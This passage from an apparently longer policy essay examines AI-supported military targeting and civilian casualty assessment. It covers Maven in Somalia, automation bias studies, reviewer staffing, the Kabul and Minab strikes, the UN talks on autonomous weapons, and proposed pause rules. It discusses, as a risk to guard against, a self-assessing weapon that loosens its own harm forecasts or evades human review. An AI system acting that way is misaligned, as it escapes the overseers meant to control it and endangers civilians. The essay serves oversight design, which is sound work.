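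The timing makes it hard to isolate Maven's effect. In 2017, before Maven arrived, President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities". *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (Space Daily, 2019), citing Amnesty International, reports 34 strikes from then to the end of the year, more than in the previous five years combined. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) gives US Africa Command's own count, which rose from 35 strikes in 2017 to 47 in 2018. At the same risk per strike, that increase alone would have meant about a third more deaths.

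The rules of engagement also changed. The Intercept (2023) investigated a strike in which an American task force, operating under looser rules that the White House had approved, mistook a woman and child for an adult man and killed both. Maven might have contributed to such a mistake, failed to prevent it or played no part in it.

Older Airwars totals, which Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports by presidency, show how much depends on the choice of measure:

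| Period | Strikes and ground operations, confirmed and alleged | Alleged civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Obama | 67 | 59–157 | 88–234 |
| Trump's first term | 276 | 134–174 | 49–63 |

The lower total more than doubled, but deaths per operation fell. A supporter of AI targeting could cite the fall in deaths per operation, and a critic could cite the rise in the total. Neither change shows what effect Maven had, because the first 11 months of Trump's term came before Maven arrived and the kinds of operation may also have changed.

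The counts of civilian deaths are disputed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that in February 2020 Airwars put civilian deaths since 2007 at 71 to 139, while Africa Command acknowledged two. If the official count is right, there was almost no harm for Maven to reduce. Africa Command has accused the militant group al-Shabaab of using old or doctored footage and of coercing civilians into making false claims. But al-Shabaab also forces the local phone company to suspend service, so some real deaths probably go unreported. Extra attention from Amnesty and Airwars could have raised the recorded total even if the true number hadn't changed.

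A fairer comparison would use only strikes made under the looser rules, before and after Maven. That leaves at most 34 strikes from 2017 to compare with the 47 from 2018. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20 percent to 10 percent, we would need about 200 strikes in each group. Maven could therefore have halved the risk in Somalia, or doubled it from a low level, and the change might well not be detectable in this comparison. Shabibi's finding of no evidence that Maven reduced harm is a good reason not to treat the reduction as established, but it does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths.

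The opposing case rests mostly on what AI could do. A Lawfare article written after the school strike in Iran blames a deeply flawed targeting process and argues that the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. This is plausible, since software could notice a child whom a tired analyst overlooks. But the argument concerns a better process than the one in use, and no public study appears to show fewer civilian casualties in strikes that used AI than in similar strikes without it.

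The Pentagon could produce better evidence without putting anyone at risk. Testers could take the 216 credible cases in the files that The New York Times obtained, find any surviving pre-strike footage, and count how often the software would have warned the crew about civilians. They would also have to run it on strikes that harmed no civilians to count false warnings, because a crew that gets a warning every time will soon stop paying attention.

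## What human operators need in order to oversee the assessments

An inspector learns more by asking what a particular person had to decide, and whether that person was in a position to say no, than by asking whether there was a "human in the loop", because an officer who approves every assessment without reading it also counts as one. An assessment loop contains four such decisions: accepting the harm forecast before a strike, confirming the finding after it, approving any change to later forecasts, and restoring a system's permission to fire after a suspension. People already make the first two with help from decision-support systems. The other two would matter most for an autonomous weapon that learned from its own strikes.

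### What each decision requires

Suppose software forecasts one civilian casualty from a daytime strike on a command post beside an apartment building. Before accepting the forecast, an officer needs to know how old the images are, what resident count the software used, where that count came from, and what evidence identifies the target as a command post. The officer also needs enough time to check at least one of these facts outside the software, for example by asking an analyst who follows the district whether displaced families have moved in. Finally, the officer needs training in collateral damage estimation and the authority to refuse or postpone the strike without first persuading a superior.

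The person who confirms the software's finding after a strike needs the original video, a note of what the camera couldn't see, and any reports from hospitals and neighbours. This person usually has hours or days for the review. The reviewer must be skilled in reading images, and either the reviewer or a colleague must speak the local language and know how people there report deaths. The reviewer must also be free to enter "unresolved", call a hospital or ask for a site visit, and should not belong to the unit that carried out the strike.

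Approving a change to the forecasts is closer to a statistician's job. The reviewer needs a list of the strikes that only the new version would allow, the number of past strikes whose results investigators established on the ground, and an estimate of how much harm the assessments miss. A targeting officer probably can't judge all of this alone, and neither can a statistician who has never planned a strike. The reviewers can take weeks if the system keeps using its old forecasts in the meantime. They also need the authority to reject a change that the unit wants.

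A commander who has lost the use of a weapon will often press for its suspended permission to be restored. Whoever decides needs the results of the review, an account of what has changed since the suspension, and enough legal and technical knowledge to question both. That person should be outside the commander's unit and not bound by its deadline. Arkin's rule that two people must agree to free a restrained weapon follows similar reasoning.

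An inspector could look for these signs that somebody lacked what they needed:

| Decision | Warning sign | What should happen if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the forecast | Officers approve forecasts faster than they could open the images | No strike |
| Confirm the finding | Reviewers enter "no harm" with no source except the strike video | The case stays unresolved |
| Approve a change | Nobody can produce the list of newly allowed strikes | The old forecasts stay in use |
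| Restore permission | The weapon returns to use before the review ends | The suspension continues |

The last column is easy to overlook. If a finding of "no harm" becomes final unless somebody objects within a day, an understaffed office will confirm hundreds of findings by doing nothing. When troops are under attack, refusing to strike without an answer can put them at greater risk, so a commander may reasonably want an exception for self-defence. The other three rows involve no such emergency.

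The share of recommendations that people accept is a poor measure of their attention. If the software is right in 98 of 100 cases, a careful reviewer will accept about 98 and a careless one 100. An inspector could instead plant known errors in the queue, such as video from an old strike that killed civilians, falsely labeled "no harm". A careful reviewer would reject most of these or mark them unresolved, while a careless one would accept them. The planted cases belong in the review after the strike, where they can't interfere with a decision to fire.

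### Experiments on automation bias

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how easily a machine could change people's minds about killing in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 students and online volunteers saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and decided whether to fire a drone's missile at the target. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer.

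The robot's advice was random. When it contradicted the participants' decisions, they reversed them 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, so deferring to the robot made the participants much less accurate. Making the robot more humanlike had only a modest effect.

These participants had seen each picture for less than a second, and nobody had told them how reliable the robot was. It was reasonable for them to change an uncertain answer when a seemingly competent robot disagreed. A targeting officer has training, longer video and colleagues to ask, so the 58 and 67 percent are not estimates of how often officers would defer to the software. But an officer looking at a collapsed roof may be just as uncertain and know just as little about how often the software is wrong in such cases.

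Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a broader group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more without improving their judgement. However, the study compared members of the public with different backgrounds and did not test a course on operators.

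Medicine has better evidence about trained people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to grade, along with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
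| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists read only about 45 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. That figure is rough because the group was small.

Training people to use AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, although they were free to ignore the advice.

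Doctors are more like targeting officers than students are, but doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right. Strike reviewers rarely find out whether an assessment was right, so they have less chance to learn when the software is unreliable. No public experiment appears to have tested military reviewers on findings made after a strike.

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. Planted cases could help here too, because they make what the reviewer is looking for less rare.

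As another precaution, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people judging simulated criminal cases were more accurate when they did this than when they saw an AI system's wrong advice first. This helps only partly, since Holbrook's participants also answered first and then changed their minds. But it leaves two answers for each case, so an inspector can count how often the reviewer deferred to the software and check whether those changes were right.

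Suppose software detects ten of 100 harmful strikes and wrongly clears the other 90. Suppose also that a reviewer with hospital lists and local contacts would independently identify 45 of those 90, bringing the total to 55. If the reviewer defers to the software on 30 of those 45, the total falls to 25. A reviewer with only the same video as the software might add almost none, however alert they are.

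### Decision speed in the Iran war

Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that American forces in the 2026 war used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. This is the best official figure on the war's pace, and it works out to about 21 targets an hour, or one every three minutes. The AI served as decision support.

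One officer checking every strike would have had less than three minutes per strike, while ten officers working at the same time would have had almost half an hour. The statement doesn't include how long anyone spent, and planners had probably studied many of the targets before the war. The strike on the school in Minab suggests that earlier study helps only if somebody checks that the information is still current.

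Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. AI could therefore give an officer a better forecast as well as a faster one. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. That distinction blurs when damage reports produce new target lists within minutes. The officer approves the next strike, but the target may be on the list because of the software's assessment of the last one. According to Oliverio, witnesses at the congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

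Reviewing the strikes afterwards would take fewer people than the pace suggests. Admiral Cooper's count for the war was 13,629 munitions. Suppose this meant 13,500 strikes, which is probably too many because some targets take several munitions, and that each strike needs two hours of review:

13,500 strikes × 2 hours = 27,000 hours

27,000 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 13.5 person-years

The two-hour review time is an assumption. Two hours might be enough to watch the video, search for local reports and call a hospital, but not to visit the site. The next table shows how the result changes with a shorter or longer review. Its last column gives the number of reviewers, working 12-hour shifts, who would have been needed to keep up with 2,000 strikes in the first four days.

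| Review time per strike | Total hours | Person-years | Reviewers needed to keep up in the first four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3,375 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 2 hours | 27,000 | 13.5 | 84 |
| 10 hours | 135,000 | 67.5 | 417 |

Most findings don't have to be made as fast as the strikes happen. Thirty-eight people could do all of the two-hour reviews in 90 eight-hour working days. Even if a second person independently checked every case, the total would be 27 person-years, which is small for a campaign of this size. Finding enough people who speak Persian and can read strike video could be harder than paying them. But these numbers provide little evidence that modern war is too fast for anyone to examine the results.

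Reviews would have to keep up only if their results decided where the force could strike next. A force could avoid that by freezing its forecasts until the reviewers caught up.

### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

There are three main ways to divide the work between people and a system:

| Arrangement | What people do | What happens if communications fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each assessment | Accept it before the system may act on it | The system waits |
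| Supervision with a veto | Watch, and step in to stop it | The system continues, unless its designers made it stop |
| Limits set in advance | Fix the place, time, types of target and number of strikes | The system continues within the limits |

Approval gives a person the clearest chance to refuse an attack, but it is the slowest arrangement and becomes a formality if the approver has no time or information. The military case for the other two arrangements is largely that approval can take too long and communications can fail. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time to approve each shot. If an enemy jams the link to a drone that needs approval for every attack, the drone can't attack. Radio signals can also reveal where the operators are.

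According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross updated in March 2026, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time. Forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. That record is better evidence for relying on an operator's veto at sea than over a city, where the operator would need to find out who was in a building.

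A veto is useful only if the supervisor can finish checking the assessment before the weapon fires. Suppose one person supervises several weapons that together propose six strikes an hour at random times, and each check takes three minutes. Another proposal will arrive during about a quarter of the checks. At 21 proposals an hour, that rises to about 65 percent. If the supervisor has only one minute to veto a strike, they can't finish any check in time.

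Setting limits in advance avoids this problem because the commander makes the judgement earlier. A commander might let a drone attack one type of rocket launcher in a ten-kilometre square for two hours, with at most five strikes. The commander then has to foresee everything that could happen within those limits. If a family takes shelter beside a launcher in the second hour, nobody will reconsider whether the drone should attack it.

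The cap on strikes is useful when the harm forecast may be wrong. If the true chance of harming civilians is 10 percent per strike, a weapon that makes five strikes has a 41 percent chance of doing so at least once. With 50 strikes, the chance is more than 99 percent. But if 500 copies of the weapon each make five strikes, about 250 of those 2,500 strikes will harm civilians. The cap therefore has to cover all weapons that run the same software. A weapon that has lost contact can't get a count of the others' strikes, so commanders would have to divide the total among the weapons before launch.

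The arguments for autonomy based on speed and jamming apply to the decision to fire. They don't justify letting a weapon confirm its own casualty findings or loosen its own forecasts, because both can wait until it is back in contact. A force could set limits in advance for the attack and still require human approval for everything the system learns from it. Some commanders would object that monthly software updates are too slow against an enemy who adapts overnight, which is a good reason to review changes quickly.

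### Safeguards across the whole targeting process

Larry Lewis, whose work on Afghanistan supplied much of the evidence on missed casualties, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the person who pulls the trigger. In a 2018 report for CNA, he pointed out that about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, even though people made the decisions. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Having a person make the final decision on an autonomous weapon's strike would not have protected those girls if that person had seen the same image and made the same mistake.

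From 2009, planners in the international force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian life in an area in advance, so that soldiers had fewer judgements to make in a hurry. Lewis found that such measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. He recommends a similar "safety net" for autonomous weapons, with safeguards in planning, policy, testing and use. Forces would begin in settings where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as underwater or in air defence, and move to harder settings only after learning from these.

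Lewis also wants the UN talks to focus on the outcome, fewer mistaken attacks, rather than on human control as a procedure. As a comparison, he cites early self-driving cars, which had more crashes than ordinary cars although they obeyed the traffic rules and were never at fault. CNA suggests that if autonomous weapons made fewer mistaken attacks than soldiers do, using them might count as a feasible precaution under the law of war.

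A final approval can't repair a bad target file, but judging a weapon by its outcomes requires reliable casualty counts. A self-driving car's crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report, while deaths from a strike can go unrecorded. If a weapon fails to count most of the deaths it causes, it will look safer than a soldier whose mistakes journalists investigate. Until forces count casualties much better, inspectors will also have to check whether reviewers had the video, the time and the right to refuse.

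### The Red Cross, the Pentagon and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the strictest rules. It reads existing law as requiring the people who use an autonomous weapon to judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. It also wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all others, the treaty would limit the targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and require human supervision and a way to switch them off.

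The Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, so a weapon that assesses its own collateral damage would have little to assess. It also argues that a weapon is probably indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal, if machine learning can change how it works during an attack in ways the user can't foresee. A weapon that lowered its own harm forecasts between strikes could easily fit that description. The restrictions in the paper's summary apply before and during an attack, and none requires anyone to look for casualties afterwards.

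The US Defense Department asks for less. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each strike. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions. The directive doesn't explicitly require anyone to count civilian casualties after a strike. A separate instruction from December 2023 requires American forces to assess civilian harm from their operations, whatever weapon they used, but carrying it out depends on staff and data systems that the Pentagon has since cut back.

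States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, their expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not fully reflect states' progress.

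The review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented it. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked it. The 128 member states instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. According to Jurist, campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

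The states also disagree about what human control means. The September text requires "control and human judgment", which Greece accepted although it preferred an earlier version. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, Turkey stated for the record that the phrase should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes, including the deletion of important paragraphs.

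The agreed description of an autonomous weapon covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. This may be broader than its drafters intended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that it could include parts of a network that are not weapons themselves, and might make them subject to legal review. On that reading, a separate damage assessment program could count as part of the weapon if its findings helped choose the next target.

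The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's earlier working draft from December 2025, would have states limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks. States would also take measures against automation bias and ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its "mission parameters" without human intervention.

That last rule may have a gap. If a weapon lowers its harm forecasts while the commander's limit on forecast harm stays the same, a developer could argue that no mission parameter has changed, even though the weapon may now attack places that were previously off limits. The September text kept a paragraph on mission parameters, and Turkey said it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised. Negotiators could close the gap by applying the rule to any change that expands the set of strikes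 a weapon may make.

The December draft requires more of states after a strike than the Red Cross's list of limits does. It would require them to have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. But a strike can kill a civilian in a nearby house without breaking the law, and the draft would not then require anyone to find out why the damage forecast was wrong.

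## When to suspend strikes and who should investigate

A pause rule is a condition, set in advance, that suspends strikes, or a system's authority to make them, until people have reviewed what happened. It would require a force to find out why a forecast was wrong before using the same method again. The law already requires attackers to call off an attack if they learn that the target is civilian, but that duty covers only the attack under way, and the next strike may have the same fault. Brian Hudson (2026) points out in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that civilian deaths in AI-supported American operations do not automatically suspend any of the tools involved. Arkin and Ulam's guilt limit was a pause rule for a single robot, and it ran only in simulation.

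### What a pause rule has to specify

"Suspend operations after serious civilian harm" is too vague to use, because a commander could dispute almost every word of it. For weapons that attack buildings, a usable rule might look like this (the numbers are only examples):

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence from any source that a strike killed three or more civilians missing from the forecast, or hit a school or hospital |
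| What stops | Within an hour, attacks on buildings by every weapon that runs the same model version or uses the same target list |
| Who can lift it | An officer outside the command that made the strike, together with a technical reviewer |
| On what evidence | The cause, a list of other targets with the same fault, and a passed retest on the strike that went wrong |

What stops is the hardest part to set, because it should depend on the cause:

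| Fault | Smallest pause that would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|
| One drone has a damaged camera | That drone |
| A model mistakes irrigation pipes for rockets | Every weapon running that version |
| The occupancy table misses displaced families | Strikes near homes in that district, with any weapon |
| The target list contains an outdated entry | Every target on the list that nobody has rechecked |
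| A crew ignored a warning | That crew, or its unit |

On the first day, nobody knows which of these faults is responsible. The safest approach is to start with a fairly wide pause and narrow it as investigators rule out causes. The US military does this with aircraft. After an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight airmen, the services grounded the whole fleet for three months, because other Ospreys could have had the same defect. The same reasoning applies to strikes, although suspending them in the middle of a war has more serious consequences than grounding a transport aircraft.

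The pause should end when someone produces the evidence. If it expired after ten days, a command could wait it out without learning anything. Hudson concedes that war is different from software, but he compares the pause to the way software companies stop releasing new versions when a service has failed more often than agreed, and resume once engineers have fixed the problem.

### Three kinds of trigger

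A force could pause when its own system finds harm, when an outsider alleges it, or when nobody has assessed a strike at all. Each of these triggers misses something:

| Trigger | What it catches best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own finding | People visibly hit in the open | People under roofs, and victims the system takes for fighters |
| An outside allegation | Deaths indoors and mistaken identities | Places with no survivors, phones or reporters |
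| No assessment by a deadline | Strikes that nobody followed up | Strikes that somebody assessed badly |

The system's own finding is the fastest of the three, but it would not have suspended strikes after the one on the school near Raqqa, where the images showed only rubble. An outside allegation would have done so, though allegations can be slow to take effect if officials wait to be convinced. On 3 May 2023, American forces said they had aimed a strike in Syria at a senior al-Qaeda figure. Rescue workers reported the same day that the strike had killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer (Airwars, 2023). The military took more than a month to open an inquiry and about a year to acknowledge that it had killed a civilian by mistake.

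Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strikes harm civilians, that the system detects ten of those 100, and that local people report 60. If the two are independent, a force that acts on both will respond to 64 harmful strikes:

100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 64

Nobody detects or reports the other 36. Only a deadline for assessing every strike could uncover them, and only if the assessment uses more than the same video. If the rule had accepted the 82-second video review from Zerai as an assessment, the deadline would have passed without a pause in strikes. For a strike beside an occupied building, the rule could require at least a call to a hospital or a local contact.

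The deadline also removes an incentive to avoid investigating. If only a finding of harm can suspend strikes, a unit can keep its permission to fire by never looking for civilian casualties.

False reports could cause too many pauses. If local people also mistakenly report harm after 5 percent of the 900 harmless strikes, the force receives 45 false reports along with the 60 true ones. At the pace of the first four days of the war with Iran, the force would receive about 210 reports in four days, and strikes would hardly ever resume if each report stopped them all. So a pause should require a report of serious enough harm. A report of one injured person might start an inquiry, while a report of a bombed school would start a pause.

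### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians in a courtyard in Kabul. Seven of the ten were children. People made every decision, so the last column of the timeline is a reconstruction of what a self-assessing weapon would probably have recorded:

| Date | What people did or said | Probable entry by a self-assessing system |
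|---|---|---|
| 29 August, over eight hours | A strike cell follows Ahmadi's car and concludes that it carries a bomb | Target identified, with more confidence after each stop |
| 29 August, two minutes before the launch | The crew overlooks a child visible in the video | A child, if the software searches the whole picture for people |
| 29 August, after the strike | Central Command announces that it has removed an imminent threat and has no indications of civilian casualties | Vehicle destroyed; second explosion confirms the bomb |
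| 1 September | General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, calls it a "righteous strike" | No change |
| 10 September | The New York Times reports that Ahmadi worked for an American aid group and had been loading water containers | No change, unless the system reads the news |
| 17 September | General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admits that all ten dead were civilians | People correct the entry |
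| 3 November | An official review blames confirmation bias, among other errors | No change to the model, unless people retrain it |

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Three days before the strike, a bomb at Kabul airport had killed 13 American troops, and the strike cell was looking for the next attacker. Mahshie (2021), in *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, describes how the cell, working in Qatar, built up a series of assumptions over the eight hours. According to the inquiry documents that Airwars reviewed, the cell treated the way Ahmadi drove and the "careful" way he loaded the car as evidence against him. A massive second explosion after the missile hit seemed at first to prove that the car had held explosives, but officials later thought a propane or gas tank was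 the more likely cause.

A system that did not revise its identification of the target would have made the same mistake. It would have recorded the second explosion as evidence that the identification was correct, and might then have learned to treat careful loading as a sign of a bomb.

The sensors did pick up some of the harm. Documents that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit and published in 2023 show that analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike. Within three hours, they assessed that at least three children had died. A rule triggered by the force's own finding could have started a review that afternoon, 19 days before the public admission.

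But the analysts had seen children beside a man they still believed was a terrorist, so investigators with only that finding would have asked why nobody noticed the children, instead of whether he was the right target. Reporters had to speak to Ahmadi's family and colleagues to show that he was not.

A pause would have stopped few strikes, if any, in Kabul, because this was the last known American air strike before the troops left. It would have helped elsewhere, wherever other cells were using the same methods. Larry Lewis, who has analysed thousands of strikes, told Schifrin and Rogin of PBS NewsHour that he had seen the same patterns "over and over again". He said the military "seems to have amnesia" about problems it has already identified. McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command both denied that there was a systemic problem.

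### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children.

The death toll varies by source, and most of the figures come from Iranian officials. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reported at least 175. Some later counts are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead and that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026) supports the lower range, reporting that the mission attributed at least 178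 deaths to two strikes, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for the school. Iranian state media have reported 168.

The cause appears to be an outdated target record. The school building once stood inside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a barrier separated the two by 2016, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the school also had its own entrance by then. But the data Central Command received from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report,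 says the note went unseen and the systems involved did not share data.

The UN mission gives a somewhat different account. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not adequately verify it. Both accounts could be true, since a tip about a commander could have led planners to a building their records already listed as military. The press accounts rest mostly on unnamed officials and preliminary findings, so details could change.

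No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear whether the school was among them. In March, officials told reporters that the mistake was probably ordinary human error and unlikely to have come from new technology, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. The software could still have played a smaller part, such as ranking the site highly or passing on the old label without a warning. The Pentagon has not disclosed what the software did with this target.

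A weapon that assessed its own strike in Minab would probably have recorded a success. The Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026), summarising CNN, says that the military's assessment after the strike covered only whether it had hit and destroyed the intended target, which was the school building. Yet an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school. The school also had a public website. Software could have compared the point of impact with a current list of schools and triggered a pause without detecting any victims. It would have had to act quickly, because American forces hit the neighbouring base again within about two hours.

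The official inquiry has taken much longer:

- On 11 March, news organisations reported a preliminary American finding that US forces were responsible.
- In April, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report. Egypt Independent, which carries CNN's reporting, says that Central Command had held on to it since.
- On 19 May, Admiral Cooper said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev.
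- On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported.
- Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike.
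- On 17 September, the UN mission published its conclusions. By then the Pentagon had moved its inquiry to a higher level but published no findings.

A US official, giving the military's side, told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the usual review and that the two could not run at the same time. The official said the delay after April came from a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That could explain why a full account took so long, but sources also told CNN that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. They could have rechecked similar targets long before finishing the report.

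The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack carried out with reckless disregard of the risk to civilians. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and Channel NewsAsia (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, which does not contradict the finding, because recklessness does not require intent to hit a school.

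The mission reached a similar conclusion about the strike in Lamerd that day, but Central Command denies launching any strikes into the city on that date. A rule that paused strikes only after the attacker confirmed responsibility would never apply to a case like this, even if the mission is right.

### What a sound investigation needs

The usefulness of a pause in strikes depends on the investigation that ends it. In guidelines published in 2019, the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for the law of war, said investigations should be independent, impartial, thorough, prompt, and as transparent as circumstances permit. These standards are sensible, but a supervisor needs to know what would satisfy them.

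Independent investigators come from outside the unit that carried out the strike, a standard American forces have often not met. They should also be able to send their report directly to whoever decides on the pause. At Minab, the general investigating the strike came from outside Central Command but had to submit the findings to it, so the command could delay the result of an investigation into its own strike.

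Investigators also need to speak to people who were there. The Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School studied 228 investigations and found that American personnel had interviewed civilian witnesses in only 21.5 percent of them, The Intercept reports. They regularly interviewed military witnesses. In most cases, therefore, investigators heard from people who had planned the strike or watched it on a screen, but from nobody who could say who had been in the house. The newest cases date from 2015, so they do not show what investigators do now.

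Site visits are best where they are safe, since physical evidence can show which weapon hit and what it damaged. Where visits are too dangerous, investigators can usually still interview witnesses by telephone. The Associated Press reconstructed the Minab strike from videos, human rights reports and interviews with civilians inside and outside Iran. Witnesses under an authoritarian government may not be able to speak freely, but their accounts still add information that cameras cannot capture. Investigators should question several witnesses separately and compare their accounts with hospital records.

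The military has to preserve the data in its original quality. In November 2015, a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, killed a child whom the crew had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object" that somebody was dragging. Airwars found that reviewers recognised the mistake when they watched the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television, which they could not have done with a few compressed seconds of video. If software took part, investigators also need the exact version and the inputs it received, because an updated model may no longer make the same mistake.

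Investigators should also look for other strikes and targets with the same fault, which an inquiry into one incident can easily miss. After Minab, that would mean searching the target database for every building whose surroundings had changed since the last check. The Columbia researchers found that lessons from investigations did not spread systematically through the military. Keeping the pause in place until someone has listed the affected strikes and targets would make the lesson harder to ignore.

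Finally, the force should publish the results with as few deletions as possible. The Kabul inquiry became public in 2023, as 66 partly redacted pages, only after a newspaper went to court. The Netherlands has gone further since a Dutch strike on Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians and led to a major investigation and policy reforms. Its defence ministry has released a database of every weapon its F-16s used in the campaign against Islamic State. Outsiders can compare the database with local reports of deaths to look for cases the ministry missed.

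### Objections to a mandatory pause

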